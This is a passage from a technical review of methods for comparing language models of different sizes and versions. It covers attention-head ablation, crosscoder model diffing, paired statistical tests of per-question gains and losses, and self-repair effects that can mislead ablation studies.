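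To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt showed each model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. For function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then inserted the head's average output from normal prompts and measured how much this helped:

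score = P(right answer, with the inserted output) − P(right answer, without it)

The two groups of heads overlapped little, but heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of each kind while keeping the top 2 per cent of the other kind, and replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Replacing outputs with zeros or with another head's output led to the same conclusion.

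Larger models therefore seem to rely on a different mechanism, which benchmark scores alone would not have revealed. It is less clear that the smallest model lacks that mechanism. Its function-vector scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. But the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also had very low scores, and the scores showed no clear trend with size. A low score may just mean that the measure works badly on that model.

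The training checkpoints also show that a model can lack a mechanism and still have some of the ability. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Some heads changed from induction heads into function-vector heads. The models began to get better at learning from examples around when induction heads appeared, long before they had strong function-vector heads.

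Which heads matter more also depends on how the ability is defined. When Yin and Steinhardt measured it as the drop in loss from early to late in a text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Neither they nor Tigges and colleagues tested whether ablation brings a larger model down to a smaller one's level.

Searches for a counterpart can also miss one that exists. Venkatesh reports that Pythia-160M has no measurable induction circuit, because it did worse than chance at completing patterns in random sequences and removing heads made no difference. But removing heads can't hurt performance on a task the model already fails. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the same model's circuit for the name task, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the model got at least 92.9 per cent of answers right on a copying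 task. Venkatesh's test was probably too hard for the small model to show what it could do.

Venkatesh's results on factual recall come closer to showing what a larger model has gained. Pythia-6.9B recalled 357 of the facts tested, and the smaller models also recalled 84 of these. Venkatesh had to remove 93 heads to destroy 80 per cent of Pythia-6.9B's performance on the 84 shared facts, but only 4 to destroy 80 per cent of its performance on all 357. This would suggest that the additional facts depend on a few heads, but the paper's results for individual layers, as described, contradict each other. Removing the heads in layer 16 destroyed all performance on the 357 facts, yet no single layer accounted for more than 30 per cent of performance on the 84, which should be among the 357.

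Models of similar size can differ too. Venkatesh had to remove 22 attention heads from Pythia-1.4B to cut its performance at completing patterns in random sequences by 80 per cent, but only 6 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh attributes the difference to architecture but acknowledges that the two families were also trained differently. In the Qwen models, groups of six or seven heads share some of their computation, so one ablation can disable a whole group. Researchers who compare models from different families may therefore mistake effects of design or training for effects of size.

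### One list of features for two models

Ablation starts from a chosen behaviour, so it cannot by itself find differences that nobody thought to test. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which does not need a chosen behaviour, though they called their work preliminary. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the internal activity of two models with one list of directions, called features. This relies on the assumptions that a network represents concepts as directions in its activity, and that it represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions.

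Both models read the same text. The crosscoder converts their activity into a strength for each feature, keeps only the strongest features, and tries to rebuild each model's activity from them. Training reduces the error in this reconstruction. Every feature ends up with one direction for model A and one for model B, and their lengths indicate how much each model uses it:

A's share = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

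A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, while a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. But training favours features that help with both reconstructions, so it tends to miss differences between the models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also found that features exclusive to one model tended to respond to many inputs and mix several meanings, which made them hard to interpret.

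Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the list for differences. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has one set of features for A, one for B and one that both share. It minimises

loss = ‖x_A − rebuilt x_A‖² + ‖x_B − rebuilt x_B‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary loss

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activity. The crosscoder rebuilds x_A from A's own features and the shared ones, and x_B from B's own features and the shared ones. The auxiliary loss revives features that have stopped responding to anything. Because A's features cannot help rebuild B's activity, training has no reason to make them shared.

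The main crosscoders had 131,072 features, with about 5 per cent (6,554) reserved for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose that share in advance, so two identical models would have received just as many "exclusive" features. The number of exclusive features therefore does not measure how much two models differ. It also depends on the crosscoder's total number of features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that in a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, a crosscoder with more features split one or two important ones into about six.

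### Testing the crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and gave each of two simulated models 51 concepts that the other lacked. They applied a random transformation to the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions exceeded 0.8.

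The dedicated-feature design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the list was too short to hold every concept. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

Nobody knows in advance which concepts are exclusive to one real model, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate mapping from one model's activity to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They steered both models by adding the original direction to one model's residual stream and the translated direction to the other's, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Among features with a clear effect, those from the dedicated-feature crosscoder were more likely to get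 the maximum score of 5 than the most exclusive features from a standard crosscoder.

Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further, and found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not known about this behaviour beforehand, so the method can find differences that nobody was looking for.

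The results varied across five runs with different seeds or different numbers of reserved features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower features for particular Chinese political positions in two or three. A feature's absence from one run is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

Most of the features that the method labelled exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they intend the method as a first screening of a new model, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm that further tests can rule out. This is reasonable for a safety audit, but less so for showing that a smaller model lacks a capability, because every false positive is then a mistaken claim of absence.

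### Features and capabilities

The differences that Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight all concern attitudes, refusals or a model's identity. The models they compared were also broadly similar in size, with 8 billion parameters each in one pair and 20 and 8 billion in the other. These results don't establish that a crosscoder would detect a capability missing from a model a tenth or a hundredth the size of the one it is compared with.

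Crosscoders leave some of the models' activity unexplained, and a rare skill could depend on that part. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders explained about 82 per cent of the variation. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports about 87 per cent when comparing an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

A more basic objection, which Jiralerspong and Bricken raise themselves, is that a feature found in only one model need not be a capability. An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no simple equivalent in the other, but the other model may still have the concept. One of their examples with the maximum exclusivity score was a feature for floating islands. Strengthening it made Llama write about islands, while Qwen produced repetitive text about "the user" when steered with the translated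 direction. This does not show that Qwen cannot describe an island.

Suppressing the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, but in most cases the model then invented text instead of reciting the real work. The feature controlled whether the model refused, but had little to do with its ability to recite the work.

Changes in features during training don't always match changes in ability. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare Pythia checkpoints and found that features which responded to particular words were replaced by more abstract grammatical ones. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off.

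Researchers would need several tests to show that an exclusive feature reflects a capability. They would first check that the feature is active when the larger model solves problems that the smaller one fails. Removing it should lower the larger model's score on those problems much more than removing a random feature of similar strength, and should leave performance on other tasks mostly unchanged. They would also have to search the smaller model's other layers, and combinations of its features, for anything that performs the same function in another form.

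Even then, the smaller model might succeed with better prompts, more attempts or a little fine-tuning. If it did, the feature would reflect a difference in how the models represent the skill or how readily they use it. If it still failed with this help, the internal and behavioural evidence would support each other.

Researchers could test the method on models whose differences they already know. The OLMo models with planted tasks would be suitable, because the larger ones learned tasks that the smaller ones did not. A useful crosscoder would flag the features for those tasks as exclusive to the larger model, but not the features for tasks that both models learned. Comparing two models of the same size, trained with different seeds, would show how many features the crosscoder flags as exclusive when neither model has a capability that the other lacks.

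## Whether the larger model is better on every input

Average benchmark scores show only the net difference between two models. If a larger model gets 50 more questions right out of 1,000 than a smaller one, it may get right everything the smaller model does plus 50 more. Or it may get 250 right that the smaller model misses, and miss 200 that the smaller model gets right.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions once:

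| | Smaller model right | Smaller model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model right | 600 | 110 |
| Larger model wrong | 60 | 230 |

The larger model scores 71 per cent on 1,000 inputs and the smaller one scores 66 per cent. On 170 discordant inputs, only one model is right, the larger on 110 and the smaller on 60. The 5-point gap is therefore (110 − 60)/1,000. The larger model may really be worse on the 60 inputs that only the smaller one got right, or it may have failed by chance on a single attempt.

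### Testing the average gap

The gap itself could be partly luck, because a different 1,000 questions would have produced a different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one set of questions to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes two ways to calculate it. The unpaired version treats the two scores as if they came from different tests:

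√(0.71 × 0.29/1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34/1,000) ≈ 2.1 points

The paired version uses the difference on each question, which is +1 for the 110, −1 for the 60 and 0 for the rest:

√((0.11 + 0.06 − 0.05²)/1,000) ≈ 1.3 points

A 95 per cent confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.9 to 9.1 points unpaired and 2.5 to 7.5 paired. The paired interval is narrower because the models mostly do badly on the same questions (their results here have a correlation of 0.61). Miller recommends the paired version whenever two models answer the same questions.

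McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the discordant inputs. If the models were equally good, each of the 170 would be as likely to favour one model as the other, so about 85 would go each way. The test statistic is

(110 − 60)² / (110 + 60) ≈ 14.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and one as high as 14.7 about one time in 8,000, so the larger model is almost certainly better on average at questions like these.

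These calculations assume that the questions are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error of a model's score was three times the one calculated under that assumption. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) provides a more extreme case, in which models had to reject engineering problems that contained a flaw. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the older Sonnet 5 both answered 24 flawed problems. Only Sonnet 5.5 was right on 19 of them, and there were none that only Sonnet 5 got right. If the problems were independent, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 260,000 times. But they came from only five designs, and an exact two-sided test that counts each design once cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Even if the problems were independent, the result would be compatible with Sonnet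 5 alone being right on up to 12 per cent of such problems.

A discordant share of 17 per cent is not unusual. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. By this rule, if two models both score about 70 per cent, one would be right and the other wrong on roughly 21 per cent of the questions.

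### Separating losses from noise

McNemar's test does not show whether any of the 60 losses is real. The larger model could be at least as likely to succeed on every question and still produce the same table. Suppose that on 430 of the questions the smaller model succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the larger one 80 per cent. With one attempt each, only the smaller model will be right on 14 per cent of them (0.7 × 0.2), or about 60, and only the larger model on 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8), or about 103. If the larger model also always solves 7 questions that the smaller one never solves, and the two always agree on the rest, there will be about 110 gains and 60 losses, and all the losses will be due to chance.

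Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, developed a way to tell the two apart. They trained BERT in five sizes, from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers). BERT first learns from general text (pre-training), then needs fine-tuning for each task. They pre-trained each size with ten random seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model five times on each task, which gave 50 models per size for each task. The three tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and whether a film review is positive.

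Comparing a single model of each size would have given a misleading answer, because models of the same size also disagree on many inputs. On the sentence task, a Large model was wrong on 4.5 per cent of inputs that a Base model (the next size down) got right, and right on 7 per cent that Base got wrong, so the two disagreed on 11.5 per cent. But two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8 per cent, though their accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. When their pre-training seeds also differed, they disagreed on 10.6 per cent, almost as much as Base and Large did.

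Zhong and colleagues therefore measured instance accuracy, which is how often models of one size get a particular input right, averaged over both kinds of seed:

instance accuracy of size s on input i = average over seeds of c

where c is 1 if a model is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 45 of the 50 Mini models and 10 of the 50 Large ones get an input right, its estimated instance accuracy falls from 90 to 20 per cent. The larger model is better on every input only if no input's true instance accuracy falls as size increases.

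### A lower bound on the losses

With a limited number of runs, some inputs will seem to get worse by chance. To estimate how many, Zhong and colleagues divided the same models into two mixed groups, each with five pre-trained models of the smaller size and five of the larger. The groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is noise. For any chosen size of drop t, and on average over seeds,

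share of inputs that truly get worse ≥ share with a drop of at least t from smaller to larger − share with a drop of at least t between the mixed groups

The share of inputs with a large drop in the original comparison, minus the share in the mixed comparison, cannot on average exceed the true share of inputs that get worse. The mixed comparison replaces half of the larger models with smaller ones and half of the smaller models with larger ones. If the larger models are truly at least as good on an input, neither change makes a large drop less likely, so the input adds at least as much, on average, to the mixed share as to the original share. An input that truly gets worse can raise the difference by at most one input's worth.

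On the sentence task, accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points from Mini to Large on 4.22 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.35 per cent between the mixed groups. The Large models were therefore truly worse on at least about 4 per cent of inputs, although their overall accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. On 0.48 per cent of inputs, every Mini prediction was right and every Large prediction was wrong.

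The proof requires independent runs, and five fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained model are not independent. The researchers therefore combined each set of five into a single prediction, leaving ten predictions per model size. Treating all 50 as independent would have raised the bound to 6 per cent. They also chose the t that gave the highest bound, and estimate that this inflated it by at most about a tenth. Across the three tasks, the bounds ranged from 1 to 4 per cent and the overall gains from 2 to 10 points.

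A more conventional method tests each input separately and corrects for the number of tests. It found that Large did worse than Mini on only 1.9 per cent of inputs, and worse than Base on none, whereas the new method found that Large did worse than Base on at least 1.2 per cent. With few runs, no single input can provide strong evidence. If two small models are right on an input and two large ones are wrong, chance alone would produce that split one time in six. The new method avoids this problem by estimating only how many inputs the larger model does worse on, without identifying them all.

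Some of the apparent losses came from wrong labels in the answer key. When a label is wrong, a larger model loses a mark for answering correctly, and a smaller model gains one for giving the same wrong answer as the key. One of the researchers checked a sample of inputs that Mini almost always got right and Large almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary inputs, without knowing which were which. On the sentence task, 66 per cent of the losses had clearly correct labels, compared with 86 per cent of the ordinary inputs. Only 9 per cent of the losses had clearly wrong labels, and most of the others were debatable. Even after allowing for wrong labels, the researchers found more losses than noise could explain, but they could not find any pattern in the correctly labelled ones.

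Losses of this kind also tend to continue. Among inputs on which the Medium models had similar accuracy, accuracy was somewhat more likely to rise from Medium to Large if it had also risen from Mini to Medium, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.33. The changes are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model size, but the correlations are too weak to predict how accuracy will change on a particular input.

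### Sampling instead of retraining

Training 50 copies of a current large model is too expensive, but testers can give each input to each released model many times and compare the success rates. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) did this with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 questions, 50 times each, using the same prompts and settings. Of these questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge, 100 tested olympiad mathematics and 300 tested whether a model follows detailed instructions.

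For each question, Xu and Wu used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large if the two models had the same success rate. Testing 500 questions at the usual 5 per cent level could produce up to 25 false alarms on average if nothing had changed. They corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/n, and accepts the first k results as changes. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted changes should then be false. If 70 of 500 results are accepted, the cutoff is 0.007. A fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would be accepted (p ≈ 0.001), but a fall from 40 to 30 would not (p ≈ 0.05). Xu and Wu also required a change of at least 20 percentage points.

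Every comparison showed both gains and losses:

| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
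| | Instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the answers between versions to remove any real difference, the procedure flagged almost nothing. However, they chose tests on which the models often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The shares would probably be lower on a test that the models nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

They also compared single attempts with the full set of answers. Drawing one answer per question from each model produced 175 apparent losses across all the comparisons, including the direct one between GPT-5.4 and Sol. The full set confirmed 87 of them. Performance hardly differed between the models on another 26 questions, 54 were uncertain, and the newer model was reliably better on 8. Single attempts also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. If the same proportions applied to the 60 losses in the first table, about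 30 would be real.

Not all of the reliable losses are losses of ability. Sol's score on the instruction test fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points under a scoring rule that tolerated small differences in format. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Sol had become less able to do the tasks, though a program that needs an exact format would still fail more often with Sol.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar mixture in smaller open models, using ten answers to each of 2,000 exam questions. The average score rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, but while performance reliably improved on 15.3 per cent of the questions, it got worse on 12.7 per cent. Qwen3-8B did worse in law, and an update to Llama did worse in physics.

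One of Cacioli's checks shows only that the Qwen losses did not outnumber the gains, not that the losses were noise. Randomly swapping the two versions' labels produced up to 299 losses (the 95th percentile), compared with the 254 observed. Keeping all 560 changed questions and tossing a coin to decide the direction of each change would give almost exactly the same 95th percentile. Many of the losses were also large. The typical changed question moved by 90 percentage points, or nine answers out of ten.

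Repeated sampling measures how much one trained model's answers vary, but not how much they would change if a developer retrained the model with different seeds. Wang lists training seeds as a separate source of noise. In the BERT experiment, seeds were the only source, because a trained BERT classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Two Large models from different pre-training runs still disagreed on 10.1 per cent of inputs. Fine-tuning contributed two to eight times as much variation as pre-training.

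This omission matters a great deal for a claim about size, but not for a customer choosing between two released models, who will use those particular models. Sol does have real losses relative to GPT-5.5, but if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 twice, the two copies might also have had reliable gains and losses relative to each other. Only the BERT experiment, which used small and now old models, links losses to size itself.

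### Where larger and newer models do worse

Researchers have found whole categories of input on which larger models do worse. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues, in which larger models without pre-training did worse on rare subgroups of the data. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues described eleven tasks, collected through a public contest, on which language models did worse as they grew, which is called inverse scaling. In one task, a question redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4.

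When researchers at Google tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same eleven tasks, six of these declines reversed at larger sizes, while performance on four tasks still got worse. A decline over one range of sizes, like a flat score, therefore does not reliably predict performance at the next size. The result on rare subgroups also does not hold generally, since larger models in the OLMo experiment learned rare planted tasks that smaller ones did not.

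Recent cases in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one are mostly scattered among individual inputs. *RouteLMT* (2026), which studied when a translation service should use a large model instead of a small one, reports an example in which the small model left the abbreviation "WA" unchanged, while the large one tried to expand it and chose the wrong place name, which changed the meaning. The study suggests that many of the large model's severe losses come from rare errors like this one rather than from the kinds of difficulty that make the small model weak.

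*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives examples of questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly and Qwen3 got wrong. In one, a teacher has 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen3 answered $2,925, the result of counting 5 weekday classes instead of 25. In the study, the older model's difficulty or low confidence did not fully explain which questions the newer model would newly get wrong. A tester therefore cannot find all the losses by rechecking only the questions that the older model barely got right.

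A model that improves overall can still make new errors on a routine task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of several models on judging how well documents match a search. With one prompt, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older model had judged correctly.

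### Measuring the overlap in errors

The table of 1,000 questions can also be reduced to a single measure of how similar the models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Error consistency, which other researchers introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

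The two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. In the table, the observed agreement is 0.83. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.71 × 0.66 + 0.29 × 0.34 ≈ 0.57, and the smaller model alone would be right on about 191 questions instead of 60. The observed and expected agreement give a k of about 0.61. If the larger model solved every question that the smaller one solved, k would be 0.88. It could not reach 1, because the two accuracies differ.

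A k of 0.61 can occur even when the larger model is at least as good on every question, as it was in the earlier example with 430 uncertain questions. So it does not prove that either model has abilities the other lacks, and repeated sampling is necessary here too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the measure in two ways. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it treats a 51 per cent preference for an answer the same as a 99 per cent one. Their measure, CAPA, replaces observed agreement with the probability that the two models would choose the same option:

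observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

It also adjusts the expected agreement for the number of wrong options. With four options, two independent models that are both wrong would choose the same wrong answer one time in three.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Because the comparisons were between models of similar accuracy, they do not show that a large model can do everything a small one can.

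Another of their experiments addresses that question more directly by comparing models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for particular tasks, with models of 7 to 9 billion. After fine-tuning on correct answers, the larger models got an average of 86.3 per cent of questions right across 15 tasks. At least one model in each pair was right on an average of 89.2 per cent, so the smaller model alone was right on about 3 per cent. Some of that is probably noise from individual training runs. But a lack of elicitation is unlikely to explain most of it, because the larger models were also fine-tuned on the tasks.

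### Searching for disagreements

All of these methods need a set of questions. Model-diff, Liu and colleagues' method described earlier, instead searches for texts on which two models' losses differ. It starts with random tokens and changes them step by step until one model assigns the text a fairly low loss. The researchers exclude texts with the very lowest losses because these are mostly meaningless repetition. They then reweight the sample so that every text in the chosen range counts equally.

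They checked the sampling on eight-digit sequences, since there are only 100 million and every one could be tested. The sampled proportions of agreement and disagreement closely matched the true ones. They then compared the small and medium versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 on texts of 25 tokens. Among texts to which the small model assigned high probability, the medium model had a higher loss than the small model on about 50 for every one on which it had a lower loss. The ratio was similar when the models' roles were swapped.

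This does not mean that each model is better on half of all text. Choosing texts because one model gives them a low loss favours that model, just as a test made up of questions one student got right would favour that student. A higher loss can also be better if the text is nonsense. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to rate some of the texts on which the models disagreed, from 0 for bad to 1 for good. The average rating was 0.56 for texts to which the small model gave the lower loss and 0.58 for those to which the medium model did. Liu and colleagues judged the medium model better overall because it gave the lower loss on more of the good texts, but many of the texts to which only the small model gave a high probability were also sensible. To find out whether the medium model had lost an ability, a tester would have to turn those texts into questions with known answers and ask both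 models each question repeatedly.

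## How duplicated computation distorts ablation

Ablation can mislead researchers when several parts of a network do the same work. Suppose a smaller and a larger model both score 80 out of 100 on a task. The smaller model has one attention head that does the job, head A. The larger model has two, A and B, and either is enough:

| Heads removed | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|
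| None | 80 | 80 |
| A | 0 | 80 |
| B | (no such head) | 80 |
| A and B | (no such head) | 0 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that the smaller model depends on head A and that the larger model uses neither head. Removing both heads from the larger model shows that the second conclusion is wrong. Without that test, the researcher may credit the larger model with a new mechanism that it doesn't have.

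Researchers call this duplication redundancy. Complete redundancy is an extreme case, and more often other parts make up for only some of the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and later parts make up 70 per cent of the loss when a researcher removes it:

total effect = 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 logits

If the lead starts at 2 logits, ablating the head lowers the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability from 88 to 80 per cent. Without repair, the share would fall to 50 per cent. A head in another model that adds 1 logit, with no repair, has a total effect of 1 logit, so ablation alone makes it seem more important than the first head, which adds 2.

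### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across this problem while tracing how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, does the name task, indirect object identification. The model gets the task right 99.3 per cent of the time. Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began copying the name instead.

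*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads hide the effect of removing the name movers. Removing the three name movers reduced the correct name's average lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, which shows that the backups' response supports the answer.

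The term "backup" describes only what these heads do in this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that, on a broader range of text, some of them copy names even when the name movers are intact.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with replacements for those parts. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for spare heads, though it might contribute to them in models trained with it.

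The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain person plays. They removed whole attention layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct contribution of every later layer before and after. In one example, removing layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

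They found a second response in some late MLP layers, which reduce the logit of the token that the model favours. When the removed layer no longer promoted that token, these layers reduced its logit less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. Compensation was roughly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect. The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variation.

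McGrath and colleagues show with a toy model that either response can hide the effect of an ablation. One is like a spare part that takes over, and the other is like a brake that lets go. Suppose again that a head adds 2 logits and that removing it costs only 0.6:

| | Second part is a spare | Second part is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the intact model | 0 | −1.4 |
| Its contribution after the head is gone | +1.4 | 0 |
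| Loss from removing the head | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from removing the second part alone | 0 | −1.4 (a gain) |
| Loss from removing both | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Ablating only the head gives the same result whether the other heads act as a brake or a spare. With a brake, the head improved the answer by only 0.6 logits overall, so the total effect is right and the direct effect of 2 overstates the head's contribution. With a spare, the total effect leaves out most of the model's reliance on this kind of computation. Removing both groups of heads in GPT-2 Small does heavy damage, which suggests that its backups are at least partly spares.

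### Single heads on ordinary text

Names and facts might be special cases, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families read ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

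Many heads in the later layers of every model family tested showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of removing them. A figure such as 70 per cent, measured on one set of prompts, therefore can't serve as a general correction.

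Part of the repair did not come from other heads or neurons at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the factor drops to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to respond,

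change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2 per cent change in the factor offsets 38 per cent of the 0.5 loss.

How often this happens depends on the method of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The factor fell 91 per cent of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99 per cent when they used its average output, and every time when they used zeros.

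Across many layers and models, normalisation offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The researchers treat this figure as a rough indication. It covers only the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head had the greatest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. In one place they also describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair offset 70 per cent of a head's direct effect in total, and normalisation alone offset 30 per cent, normalisation would account for 43 per cent of the self-repair.

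In the last MLP layer, a few neurons that had been lowering the right token's logit lowered it less after the ablation, which also contributed to self-repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10 per cent of the direct effect over 40 per cent of the time. Rushing and Nanda did not estimate how much of the self-repair these neurons accounted for overall, because the result would have depended on small choices in the set-up. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions. The neurons that helped most differed from one text to another, and for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

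### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later parts of a network already respond to an earlier part in the intact model, many of them by counteracting it. On their account, removing the earlier part changes the signal that the later parts respond to, but doesn't switch anything on.

They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Setting the core to the values it had on the partner statement reduced this difference by 53 to 57 per cent.

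An ordinary ablation sets a neuron to one value, while Ahmad and colleagues varied it along a scale. If the neuron's activity is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, its activity at dose λ is

activity = (a + a′)/2 + λ × (a − a′)/2

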